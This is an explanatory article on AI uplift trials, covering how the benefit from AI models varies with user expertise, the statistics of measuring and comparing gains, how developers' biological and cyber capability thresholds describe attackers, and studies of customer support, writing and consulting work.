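# How the help people get from AI varies with their expertise

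## Uplift trials, user expertise and the attackers that thresholds name

Artificial intelligence (AI) models that write text and code, such as ChatGPT and Claude, help with a wide range of tasks, but they help some people more than others. Uplift is how much better people do a task with AI than similar people do without it. It varies with the task, the model and the user's existing ability. Researchers have measured uplift in workplaces, biology and computer security, with conflicting results. In some studies, less skilled users gain more and the gap between users narrows, which is called skill levelling, while in others, more skilled users gain more and the gap widens, which is called skill complementarity.

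How AI's help varies with expertise matters to employers for training and pay, and to the companies that build AI models for safety as well. Several of these companies have published capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which they say stronger safeguards are needed. Most of the thresholds for biological weapons describe a kind of person the model might help. If AI helps beginners most, the main concern is someone with bad intentions and little training, and a great many people have little training. If AI helps trained people most, the main concern is a scientist or small expert team, who are much rarer but much closer to success without the model's help. In that case, a developer that tests its model only on beginners would miss the larger gain.

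### How an uplift trial works

Researchers usually measure uplift with a randomised trial, the design that medicine uses to test drugs. They recruit participants, record their baseline expertise (their ability in the task's field before getting AI help), and randomly assign them to groups. One group gets the AI model. The control group does the same task without it, usually with ordinary internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have a search engine. Everyone has the same amount of time. Graders score the work without knowing which group produced it, and the uplift is the AI group's average score minus the control group's.

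Random assignment matters because people who choose to use AI differ from people who don't. They may be more motivated or more able, and simply comparing users with non-users would attribute the effects of those differences to the model. Random assignment tends to balance them across the two groups, though chance differences can remain. Participants still know whether they have a chatbot, which may change how hard they try. Some people in the AI group ignore the model, and some in the control group may secretly use one. Careful researchers compare the groups as originally assigned, regardless of what participants did afterwards. This comparison measures the effect of having access to AI, which can be smaller than the effect of using it well.

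Researchers cannot randomly assign expertise. A trial can therefore provide good evidence that both novices and experts gained, yet leave it unclear why their gains differ, because the experts may also be older than the novices or less used to chatbots.

Luck in the draw needs its own accounting. Imagine a trial with 20 people in each group, in which 6 of the controls finish the task (30%) and 10 of the AI users do (50%). The estimated uplift is 20 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is

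√(0.3 × 0.7 / 20 + 0.5 × 0.5 / 20) ≈ 0.15, or 15 points.

A 95% confidence interval is roughly the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, which here runs from about −10 to +50 points. If researchers repeated the trial many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true uplift.

This interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically significant, but that does not show that the model gave no help. The data are about as consistent with a gain of 50 points as with a small harm. With 200 people in each group and the same success rates, the interval would shrink to about 11 to 29 points, and the result would be significant. For a safety decision, the upper end of the interval matters at least as much as whether the interval includes zero, because a developer needs to know how large a gain the trial can rule out. Even a significant result would not show whether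 paid volunteers behave as attackers would, or whether a later model would help them more, because the interval covers only chance error.

A trial can find a clear gain from AI at one skill level and not at another without showing that the two gains differ. Suppose that 100 novices and 100 experts take part, and half of each group uses AI. Novices succeed 20% of the time without AI and 40% with it, a gain of 20 points with an interval of about 2 to 38. Experts succeed 60% of the time without AI and 70% with it, a gain of 10 points with an interval of about −9 to 29. The novices' gain is 10 points larger, but the interval for that difference is about −16 to 36, so the trial does not show which group gained more or that AI helped only the novices.

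To learn whether AI helps experts more or less than other users, researchers have to test the difference between the two groups' gains directly, which takes many participants. When a sample is split equally between the groups, the standard error of that difference is about twice that of the overall gain, so estimating it with the same precision takes about four times as many participants. Half of them must be experts, who are the hardest to recruit.

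### What studies mean by expertise

A novice has little or no training in the task's field. A technical user has relevant general training but no specialist training in the task, such as a biology graduate facing a problem in virology. An expert has advanced training or long practice in the field itself. Someone with a PhD in a neighbouring field falls between technical user and expert, so naming the PhD is clearer than picking a label.

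Where a given participant lands depends on what the researchers chose to record, and they have recorded quite different things under the one word.

Credentials are easy to check, but they are evidence only of what someone once learned. Years in the job show exposure, but some people learn little after their first year. Measured past performance, such as a score on a similar task before AI is introduced, comes closest to baseline expertise, though a short pre-test is noisy. Self-ratings are easy to collect but depend heavily on whom people compare themselves with. Skill at using AI is separate from knowledge of the field, so a person can be excellent at questioning a chatbot and spotting answers that look wrong while knowing very little chemistry.

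Ruth is an invented participant with a PhD in microbiology. After her PhD, she spent two years at the laboratory bench, then moved to a company where she has written regulatory documents for nine years. She scores in the bottom third on a pre-test of experimental planning but rates her own laboratory knowledge at 6 out of 7. She works with AI models every day and is very good with them.

Ruth counts as an expert if a study classifies people by credentials or self-rating, as fairly junior if it uses years at the bench, and as one of the weakest participants if it uses the pre-test. If her score doubles when she has AI, her result would be evidence that experts gain a lot in the credentials study and that low performers gain a lot in the pre-test study. The real cause may be her daily practice with the tool. Two research teams could report opposite patterns from the same people without either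 having made a mistake.

Developers mostly describe attackers in the language of credentials and resources, which is the language furthest from measured performance.

### The attackers in developers' thresholds

An actor tier is a class of possible attackers defined by skill and resources. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, advises companies to write threat scenarios that specify the attacker, the stages of the attack and its estimated impact. The three developers below each specify an attacker for biological threats, though they describe different people, and they mostly leave the attacker out for cyberattacks.

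OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels for each danger OpenAI tracks. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In biology and chemistry, High means that the model gives "novice" actors meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", which is closer to a technical user in the vocabulary above. A trial that recruits people with no scientific training therefore tests people less skilled than OpenAI's novice, and a poor result for them is not strong evidence that a model falls below High.

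A model can reach the Critical level for biology in two ways. The first is by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, comparable to the agents that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its most serious class. The second is by completing the whole production of a regulated or new biological threat once the model is connected to equipment, with no human involved and so no user whose expertise could be measured.

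OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks don't specify the attacker's skill level. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to attacking at scale, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human intervention, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack given only a broad goal, which anyone could type.

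This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI was still working from it in late 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published in August, repeated the Critical cyber definition almost unchanged. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document for a new model, summarised the biology levels as a novice pursuing a known pathogen and an expert pursuing a novel one. It added that the bottlenecks may differ between lone attackers, non-state groups, state programmes, insiders and autonomous AI agents. These categories describe who the attackers are and whom they work for, and most could include someone at any skill level. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still had separate biology evaluations for High and Critical.

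Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which reached version 3.4 on 8 July 2026, divides chemical and biological risk into two levels, CB-1 for weapons that already exist and CB-2 for new ones. The attacker described for CB-1 has stayed much the same for years. Before March 2025, the policy referred to significant help to people "with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)". This is again a technical user, but the description is broad. It fits a civil engineering graduate as well as a microbiology graduate, although only the microbiologist would begin with relevant knowledge.

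The attacker at the upper level has changed more than once. According to the public log of its policy's versions (Anthropic, 2026), Anthropic added a threshold in March 2025 for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes. By early 2026, CB-2 referred instead to moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Version 3.3 changed it again in May 2026. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on the policy-tracking website ConductAtlas, describes the new test as whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialist expertise throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls the change a clarification, but also wrote in its log that the update "revises" the threshold.

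The new wording seems to change the test from whether the model helps a particular kind of user to whether it can do a particular job. The user is now anyone without access to a world-leading specialist, which includes nearly everyone, even many experts.

The difference mattered in practice within weeks. In June 2026 Anthropic released one new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5 for general use, and Claude Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for a few vetted partners. In its *System Card* (2026) for the pair, Anthropic treated the model as having CB-1 capabilities and judged it to be below CB-2, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly uplift well-resourced attackers. That finding is consistent with a "below the threshold" verdict if the test is whether the model can replace the best specialists,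 but would be hard to reconcile with it if the test were whether the model helps expert-backed teams.

Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) describes attackers by their resources. It defines a critical capability level as the minimum set of abilities that a model would need to open a path to severe harm. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, that level covers uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that adds to the expected harm at severe scale. A lower "tracked" level covers the same actors where the harm would be significant but not severe. Google doesn't specify a degree or years of practice for either level. Resources and skill often go together, but a retired virologist working alone has a great deal of skill and few resources, and a wealthy group may have no scientists.

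Google also recommends less protection against theft for a model at this weapons threshold than for one that could automate AI research. Part of its reasoning is that the actors likely to gain the most uplift have low to medium resources and are unlikely to be skilled at theft. That part of the reasoning would weaken if better-resourced attackers gained more. Google's threshold for cyberattacks requires enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at severe scale, without specifying who the attacker is.

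| Threshold | Actor | Help described |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, CB-1 | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Significant help to make or obtain, and to use, known chemical or biological weapons |
| Anthropic, CB-2 (since May 2026) | Implied: anyone without world-leading specialists | Replaces that expertise throughout the development of a novel weapon |
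| OpenAI, High, biology and chemistry | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Meaningful help to create known threats, compared with 2021 tools |
| OpenAI, Critical, biology and chemistry | An expert, or no human at all | Enables a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes production of a threat unaided |
| OpenAI, High, cyber | None specified | Removes bottlenecks to attacks at scale |
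| OpenAI, Critical, cyber | None specified; a broad goal is enough | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or runs new kinds of attack, unaided |
| Google, tracked level, chemical to nuclear | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift that creates a material risk of significant harm |
| Google, critical level, chemical to nuclear | Low to medium resourced actors | Uplift that adds to expected harm at severe scale |
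| Google, critical level, cyber | None specified | Enough uplift with high-impact attacks to add to expected harm at severe scale |

Models have already reached several of these levels. Besides Anthropic's CB-1 decision, OpenAI declared GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical cyber level. Its successors, the two GPT-6.2 models released in November, are rated Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). Both companies already apply the safeguards meant for models that can help someone with basic training towards a known biological weapon, so whether a model can do this now has little effect on which safeguards they apply. The biology threshold still in question is the upper one, where the user is an expert or the model takes an expert's place.

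Uplift trials suit some rows of the table much better than others. For CB-1 or OpenAI's High level in biology, researchers can recruit science graduates and randomly assign them to work with or without AI. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, includes two trials of this general kind, one on virology protocols and another on a catastrophic biology scenario. For OpenAI's Critical level in biology, the participants would have to be experts, and it would again be hard to recruit enough of them. For CB-2, the natural comparison is between a competent team with the model and a similar team with a world-class specialist, rather than between people with and without AI, and few such specialists are available.

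Testing for the Critical cyber level hardly needs human participants. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra against real software, its experts supervised for safety but could not offer the model ideas or steer its research. The test measured what the model could do alone, so it did not measure uplift for any user.

Thresholds and trials also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help in biology against the tools of 2021, and Google measures uplift against a world without generative AI. The control group in a 2026 trial usually has today's internet, where search engines place AI-written answers above the links and much of the newer material is AI-generated. Unless the researchers block all of that, the control group gets some AI help too, and the measured uplift will tend to be smaller than the uplift the thresholds describe.

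## How the choice of measure decides who appears to gain more

Two research teams with the same definition of an expert and the same trial results can still disagree about whether experts or non-experts gained more from AI, because one team measures the gain by subtracting success rates and the other by dividing them.

### Five ways to state a gain

In a hypothetical trial, novices succeed at a task 5% of the time without AI and 15% with it, while experts go from 60% to 80%. Let p₀ be a group's success rate without AI and p₁ its rate with AI.

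| Measure | Formula | Novices | Experts | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | p₁ − p₀ | 10 points | 20 points | Experts |
| Ratio | p₁ / p₀ | 3.0 | 1.33 | Novices |
| Odds ratio | [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] | 3.35 | 2.67 | Novices |

The percentage-point difference is the number of extra successes per 100 attempts. If 1,000 novices and 10 experts each try once, AI adds about 100 successes among the novices and 2 among the experts. Anyone estimating total harm or output needs this difference and a guess at how many people will try.

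The ratio measures a group's improvement relative to its starting point, which also limits how high the ratio can go. Experts who succeed 60% of the time without AI could not exceed a ratio of 1.67 even if they succeeded every time with it, while novices who start at 5% could reach 20. The ratio also depends on whether a team counts successes or failures. AI cuts the novices' failure rate by about a tenth, from 95% to 85%, and halves the experts' rate, from 40% to 20%, so a team that used the ratio of failure rates would report that experts gained more.

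Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so the experts' odds rise from 1.5 to 4. Counting failures instead of successes only inverts the odds ratio, which is an advantage over the plain ratio. But people misread the odds ratio as a plain ratio. It is close to the plain ratio when success is rare (3.35 versus 3.0 for the novices) but much larger when success is common (2.67 versus 1.33 for the experts).

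If a task takes t₀ hours without AI and t₁ with it, the hours saved are t₀ − t₁, the share of time saved is 1 − t₁/t₀, and the speed-up is t₀/t₁. A novice who goes from 10 hours to 6 saves 4 hours, or 40%. An expert who goes from 2 hours to 1 saves only 1 hour, but that is 50%. Average times also leave out people who never finish. If AI helps some weak novices finish who otherwise would not have, their slow times enter the AI group's average and shrink the measured saving, even though these novices gained a great deal.

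The fifth measure is the share of users who newly pass a fixed bar. If S₀ is the share of a group scoring at or above the bar without AI, and S₁ is the share with AI, the gain is S₁ − S₀. (A trial compares different people, so this is the net gain after subtracting anyone who falls below the bar because of AI.) For a pass-or-fail task, it is the percentage-point difference in pass rates. For graded work, the result depends heavily on where the bar is set. Suppose AI raises novices' average score from 20 to 40 out of 100 and experts' from 60 to 70, with scores in each group following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 12. Novices gain twice as many marks as experts. But with a bar at 65, the share of experts who pass rises by 32 percentage points and the share of novices by only 2. With a bar at 35, the share of novices who pass rises by 56 percentage points and the share of experts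 by 2.

Researchers who grade work on a scale often divide the gain in the average score by the standard deviation, the typical spread of scores between people. This makes studies with different scales easier to compare, but it can also change which group appears to gain more. If novices gain 10 marks and their scores have a standard deviation of 20, they gain 0.5 standard deviations, while experts who gain 8 marks with a standard deviation of 10 gain 0.8. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 recommendations, recommends reporting the gain in both the original units and standard deviations.

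### The same choices in published evaluations

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times "more accurate" than novices without it. That figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to a little over 17%, an increase of roughly 12 percentage points, which made it roughly 3.5 times as high. The gain is large on all three measures, but the 4.16 can't be compared directly with a plain ratio from another study.

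Chance can also change a ratio a lot when the control group is small. For its 2025 system card on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. It had decided that a ratio of 5 or more, or "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk, and that a ratio of 2.8 or less would be acceptable. The control group averaged 25% and the group with Opus 4 averaged 63%, a ratio of 2.53. If the control group had averaged 22%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the acceptable level, and chance could easily shift the average of a group this small by three points. With a control average of 25%, the group with Opus 4 could not have reached either threshold for significant additional risk. Even perfect scores would have given a ratio of only 4 and, if raw uplift means the difference between scores, a raw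 uplift of 0.75. Although the measured ratio was within the acceptable range, Anthropic called the result too close to rule out the need for stronger safeguards, which seems right.

Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, got different results from two measures in the same study. They had 527 people with little specialist training write attack plans in four areas (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), some with a model and some with only a search engine. They define material uplift as a "relative increase" in capability but test for an absolute one, a statistically significant gain of at least 10% of the scale's range. Only the radiological plans met that test. The second measure was a fixed bar that required experts to rate at least 10% of the AI-assisted cases as expert-level instruction.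 All four areas passed, with shares from 19% to 69%. This measure has no control group's share to subtract, so it describes the quality of assisted work but not how much of that quality came from the model.

The absolute test also has a drawback, because it can miss large relative gains. On a 0–100% scale, a rise from 60% to 70% passes the test, but a rise from 2% to 8% does not. People with little training usually start near the bottom of the scale, so a model could quadruple their estimated chance of success without meeting the criterion.

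For speed, the choice of average can matter as much as the formula. In its system card for the later Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic asked 18 technical staff how much the model raised their productivity. The median estimate was a 100% increase, or twice the output in the same time. The mean was 220%, or 3.2 times the output, because a few people gave very high figures. One of Anthropic's conditions for ruling out that the model had reached its threshold was a median below 3 times. The survey met that condition, but would have failed it if Anthropic had used the mean. The estimates were staff members' own impressions, and there was no control group.

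### Floors, ceilings and the height of the bar

A floor effect hides uplift because a task is so hard that nearly everyone fails with or without AI. A ceiling effect hides it because the task is so easy that nearly everyone succeeds. A simple model shows how strongly the two can distort a comparison between skill levels. Suppose a person's chance of passing depends only on the gap between their skill, s, and the height of the bar, b:

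chance of passing = 1 / (1 + e^−(s − b))

This is the logistic curve, an S-shape that is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. Suppose everyone gets the same help, one extra unit of skill.

| Skill before AI | Without AI | With AI | Points gained | Ratio | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units below the bar | 1.8% | 4.7% | 2.9 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Level with the bar | 50% | 73% | 23 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
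| 4 units above the bar | 98.2% | 99.3% | 1.1 | 1.01 | 2.7 |

In percentage points, the middle user seems to gain about eight times as much as the weakest and twenty times as much as the strongest, even though all three get equal help. The gain is largest for someone who starts half a unit below the bar and ends half a unit above it, moving from 38% to 62%.

Which user gains most depends on the difficulty of the task. If the bar is raised by four units, the strongest user's unaided pass rate drops to 50%, and that user now gains 23 points while the middle user gains 3. If it is lowered by four units, the weakest user gains 23. A team that tests easy tasks would then report skill levelling, and a team that tests hard ones would report skill complementarity, even though the model gave everyone identical help in both studies. Some of the disagreement between real studies could come from differences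 in task difficulty alone.

The logistic curve makes the odds ratio the same in every row. If real performance follows such a curve, we can use the odds ratio to estimate the amount of help from pass rates. In the invented trial, this implies that AI added about 1.2 units of skill for novices and 1.0 for experts, so novices got slightly more help even though experts gained twice as many points. But nobody knows whether skill on a given laboratory or hacking task follows this curve, and when pass rates are near 0% or 100%, a few lucky passes can change the odds ratio a lot.

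*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a laboratory trial in which so few novices in either group completed the main sequence of tasks that the comparison could reveal little about whether AI helped. On one task in the sequence, AI reduced the time and the number of attempts participants needed to succeed. Finer measures like these can detect help that a pass rate misses, and researchers can run a pilot to check whether a task is too hard or too easy before paying for the full trial.

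### Testing the difference between two gains

A statistically significant gain for one group and a non-significant gain for the other do not show that the gains differ, as the trial of 100 novices and 100 experts illustrated. Andrew Gelman and Hal Stern made this point in the title of their 2006 paper, *The Difference Between “Significant” and “Not Significant” is not Itself Statistically Significant*.

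A wide gap between two p-values can be weak evidence that the effects differ. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the true effect were zero.) Gelman notes in *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) that a result with p = 0.2, which most researchers would ignore, and one with p = 0.005, which they would call very strong, are only about 1.5 standard errors apart. If they came from two identical experiments, the difference between them would be about 1.1 times its own standard error. Vanhove complains in *Assessing differences of significance* (2014) that experienced researchers mistake a difference in significance for a difference in effects as routinely as students do.

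The right test starts from the difference between the two gains, which statisticians call an interaction:

D = (p₁ − p₀ for experts) − (p₁ − p₀ for novices)

Its standard error combines the chance error of all four groups, novices and experts with and without AI. With n people in each group,

SE(D) = √(sum of p(1 − p)/n over the four groups)

D is significant at the usual 5% level if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. In the invented trial, D is 10 points. With 50 people in each group, or 200 in all, its standard error is about 10.7 points, so a trial that found these rates could not show that experts gained more points than novices.

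The same trial would have about 80% power to detect the average gain of 15 points, meaning an 80% chance of a significant result if the gain is real. Its power to detect the difference between the gains would be about 15%. Raising that to 80% would take about 1,800 people.

Gelman gives the general rule in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). In a trial that treats half of its N people, the standard error of the average effect is 2σ/√N, where σ is the spread of outcomes within groups. With equal numbers of two types of people, each combination of type and treatment has N/4 people. The standard error of the interaction, which is the difference between the two types' gains, is then 4σ/√N, twice as large. Gelman assumes that the interaction is half the size of the average effect, as when one type gains 25 and the other gains 15. Relative to its standard error,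 the interaction is therefore a quarter as large as the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so the trial needs 4² = 16 times as many people to detect the interaction as reliably as the average effect.

The 16 depends on that assumption about size. In general, the multiple is

4 × (average effect / interaction)²

If the two types gain 30 and 10, the interaction is as large as the average effect, and detecting it takes four times the sample needed to detect the average effect. If they gain 40 and 0, both take the same sample. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* tells researchers to expect about four times the sample, which fits the 30 and 10 case but is too few for the subtler differences that expertise might make. *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* includes a table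 where the total sample rises from 664 to 2,656 to 10,624 as the interaction falls from 0.6 to 0.3 to 0.15 standard deviations.

Small trials also often have too little power to compare novices with experts reliably. In Gelman's example, a study with 80% power to detect the average effect has 10% power to detect an interaction half that size, and the interaction estimates that do reach significance are on average more than three times the true size. A striking, significant difference between novices and experts in a small trial is therefore likely to be much too large, if it is real at all.

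Few uplift trials have close to the number of participants this requires. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers about 16 uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants, and only three had more than 1,000. If 110 participants were just enough to detect a trial's average effect, detecting an interaction half that size would require 1,760. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) found that AI significantly reduced the time needed to reproduce published results, but its five participants were too few to seriously investigate whether the gain varied. Larger trials, including a cyberattack trial by the research organisation RAND, are also weak on skill subgroups.

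*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies, which should aim for rich description of how AI changes people's behaviour rather than for statistical power. For example, its volunteers became confused when the AI invented details about the laboratory equipment, which a pass rate would not have revealed. This is a good reason to watch people work, and close observation may be the best use of 20 expensive experts. But it cannot support a claim that experts in general gain more than novices, because that claim is about averages.

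When participants are easier to recruit, a study can directly test whether one group gains more than another. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) compared how much AI helped people with less and more education on a work task. The less educated group gained 0.38 standard deviations more in writing and 0.39 more in content, and both differences were significant at the 1% level. However, education is only a rough stand-in for skill at the task.

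Even in a well-powered trial, the result depends on the choice of measure. If a trial of 1,800 people found exactly the invented rates, a test on percentage points would show that experts gained significantly more, a test on ratios would show that novices did, and a test on odds ratios would find no significant difference. All three would be correct, so researchers need to choose their measure before they see the data.

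### When one noisy pre-test defines skill

A pre-test score reflects both skill and luck. The lowest scorers include some people who had a bad day, and the highest include some who guessed well. When both groups take a similar test again, the same luck is unlikely to repeat, so their averages move towards the middle. This effect, called regression to the mean, can look the same as skill levelling.

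Suppose the average score is 50, and 60% of the variation between people is lasting skill and the rest is luck. With no help at all, people who averaged 35 on the pre-test will average about 41 on a second test, and people who averaged 65 will average about 59. If AI then adds 10 points to everyone's second score, the low scorers will appear to gain 16 points and the high scorers 4, though the difference comes entirely from luck on the pre-test.

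A randomised control group that works without AI fixes this part of the problem. Its low scorers also rise by 6 and its high scorers also fall by 6, so comparing the two groups within each band gives the correct gain of 10 for both low and high scorers. The risk of error is greatest when everyone works first without AI and then with it, and researchers plot each person's improvement against their first score.

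Even in a proper trial, noise in the pre-test puts some people in the wrong band, which makes the difference between bands look smaller than it is. Suppose true novices gain 20 points and true experts gain 10, and the pre-test misplaces a fifth of each. The low band then gains 18 points on average and the high band 12, so a true difference of 10 is measured as 6. Detecting the smaller difference takes nearly three times as many people. Longer pre-tests help, as does using the full range of scores instead of splitting it into two bands.

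*AI Cosmos* (2026), a study of an AI learning environment, shows how few people such bands can contain. It split learners at the median pre-test score, 46.7, so people a point apart could land in opposite halves. Learners in both halves did better with AI Cosmos than with an ordinary AI assistant. But each half had only 15 to 22 people per condition, so the benefit would have had to differ between the halves by roughly 0.9 standard deviations for the difference to be statistically significant. That is more than the average benefit, which was 0.56.

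### A checklist for claims that one group gains more

1. Find the success rate, score or time with and without AI for each group, and work out both the difference and the ratio. If they point to different groups, the claim depends on the measure.
2. Check whether "times more" refers to a ratio of rates or a ratio of odds.
3. Look for a floor or ceiling. A group near 0% or 100% without AI may have had little room to show a gain.
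4. If the result is the share of people passing a bar, ask whether a slightly higher or lower bar would change who gained more.
5. Look for a test of the difference between the gains, with its confidence interval. One significant result beside one non-significant result is not enough.
6. Count the people in the smallest group, and distrust a dramatic difference from a small trial.
7. Check that researchers measured skill before assigning people to AI, with something better than one short test, and that each skill level had its own control group.
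8. Ask whether they chose the groups and the measure before seeing the results.

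## Where less skilled workers gain more: customer support, writing and consulting

The gap between stronger and weaker workers can close because the weaker ones improve, because the stronger ones get worse, or because everyone hands in the same AI-written text. Any of these could lead to a headline saying that AI helps beginners most.

Three studies of office work made it well known that less skilled workers gain more from AI. They used models from 2020 to 2023 that are long out of date, so the size of their effects is mostly of historical interest. Their explanations of why AI narrowed the gap between less and more skilled workers are more relevant today.

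### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents at a large company that sells business software. Most worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions from small US businesses by chat. The AI tool in the study was built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. It suggested replies based on each chat, and the agent could send, edit or ignore them.

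Agents gained access to the tool at different times, mainly in late 2020 and early 2021, because they first had to attend a three-hour training session and only two people could run the sessions. The company did not assign access at random, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared the change in each agent's output after gaining access with the change over the same months among agents who didn't have the tool. If one agent goes from 2.0 to 2.5 resolved chats an hour while the others go from 2.0 to 2.2, the tool's estimated effect is 0.3 chats an hour.

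Managers chose which agents got the tool first, and those agents were already resolving more chats an hour (2.0) than agents who never got it (1.7). Comparing agents with their own past performance removes a lasting difference like this, but it would not help if managers had picked people who were about to improve. The researchers also ran an analysis based on when each agent's team, office or employer first got the tool. It showed a larger effect, so the managers' choices probably don't explain the result.

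On average, agents with the tool resolved 0.30 more chats an hour, a gain of 15%. The researchers measured baseline expertise in two ways. One was past performance, which combined speed, the share of problems solved and customer satisfaction over three months. The bottom fifth of agents on this index gained 0.5 chats an hour, or 36%, and the top fifth showed no significant change. The other was time in the job. Agents in their first month gained 0.7 chats an hour, while those with more than a year gained nothing measurable. (The widely quoted figures of 14% on average and 34% for novices come from the 2023 working paper by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and the published estimates replace them.)

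Regression to the mean could produce some of the first pattern, since agents who had a bad three months would tend to recover anyway. But output rose among the weakest, middle and strongest thirds of agents after the tool arrived, whereas luck alone should have made the strongest third's output fall. That doesn't tell us how much luck contributed to the 36%. The result for time in the job is much less vulnerable to this problem, because how long an agent has worked at the company doesn't depend on a lucky or unlucky few months.

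A ceiling doesn't explain the results well either. Chats resolved per hour has no fixed maximum. The share of problems solved already averaged 82%, so the best agents had little room to improve on it, but a ceiling wouldn't explain why both that share and customer satisfaction fell by small but statistically significant amounts among the top fifth. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that the AI's recommendations distracted these agents, or tempted them to send an adequate reply when they would otherwise have written a better one.

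### How the tool may pass on what good agents do

The company that made the tool trained it on past chats labelled with their outcomes, and gave extra weight to chats by top performers. Much of those agents' skill is tacit, such as knowing when to ask another question before offering a fix. A model can learn such habits from thousands of examples even if no one has written them down as rules. On this account, a new agent who follows the suggestions borrows the habits of the best agents, who have little to gain from suggestions based on what they already do.

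Weaker agents began to write more like stronger ones once they had the tool. Agents who followed its suggestions most closely in their first month gained close to 25%, while those who followed them least gained about 10%. Agents chose how closely to follow the suggestions, so other differences between them may have contributed to the gap.

The tool's effect also varied with how common the problem was. It shortened chats by about 10% on the most common topics, 14% on moderately rare ones, and 11% on the rarest. Agents already know how to handle common problems, and the model has few examples of very rare ones to learn from. For moderately rare problems, the model has enough examples, but an individual agent has seen too few cases.

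When the tool broke down, the researchers could see what agents had learned from it. During these outages, agents who had been using it still finished chats 15% to 25% faster than before they got it. The benefit was small a month after adoption and larger after three months. It appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had mostly ignored them. Major outages were rare, so these estimates are noisy, and customers who wrote in during one may have had different problems. Still, the pattern suggests that agents were learning from the tool more than depending on it.

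### Writing

Noy and Zhang (2023), in *Experimental evidence on the productivity effects of generative artificial intelligence*, ran a randomised trial with 453 college-educated professionals, including marketers, grant writers and managers. Each did two writing tasks of 20 to 30 minutes, such as a press release or a delicate email. Between the tasks, half signed up for ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, and could use it for the second task. The control group signed up for an unrelated text editor, so both groups had the same interruption. Professionals from the same occupations graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI.

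People with ChatGPT took about 16 minutes on the second task, compared with 27 in the control group, and their grades were 0.45 standard deviations higher. The measure of baseline expertise was the grade on the first task, a single short test. Each extra point on the first task predicted 0.41 of a point more on the second in the control group, but only 0.14 with ChatGPT. Two people who were three points apart at first would end up about 1.2 points apart without AI and 0.4 apart with it. Noy and Zhang tested the difference between the two slopes directly, and its confidence interval excludes zero by a wide margin. Regression to the mean cannot explain the difference, because the control group also took the second task and so it affects both slopes.

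AI narrowed the gap between workers in quality, but hardly at all in speed. People with low initial grades gained one to two points and people with high initial grades stayed where they were, while both groups saved about ten minutes.

Differences between writers shrank because most of them were submitting text written by ChatGPT, a much simpler reason than in customer support. A third of the people with ChatGPT reported submitting its first answer unedited. About half reported editing it, but they were active for only 3.3 minutes on average after pasting in a large block of text, and longer editing didn't go with better grades. Graders also marked raw ChatGPT output, and people who used ChatGPT scored no higher than that.

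Someone who pastes in ChatGPT's text can't score higher than that text does. This limit is below the top of the scale, since grades with ChatGPT averaged 4.5 out of 7, which left most people room to improve. People who already wrote as well as ChatGPT could only save time. A stronger model would raise the limit, and the best writers might then produce better work too.

### Consulting at BCG

The third study, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested GPT-4 with highly skilled office workers. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues recruited 758 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG) and randomly assigned them to work with or without the model. The "frontier" is the boundary between tasks the model could do well and tasks it couldn't. It is jagged because two tasks that seem equally hard to a person can fall on opposite sides.

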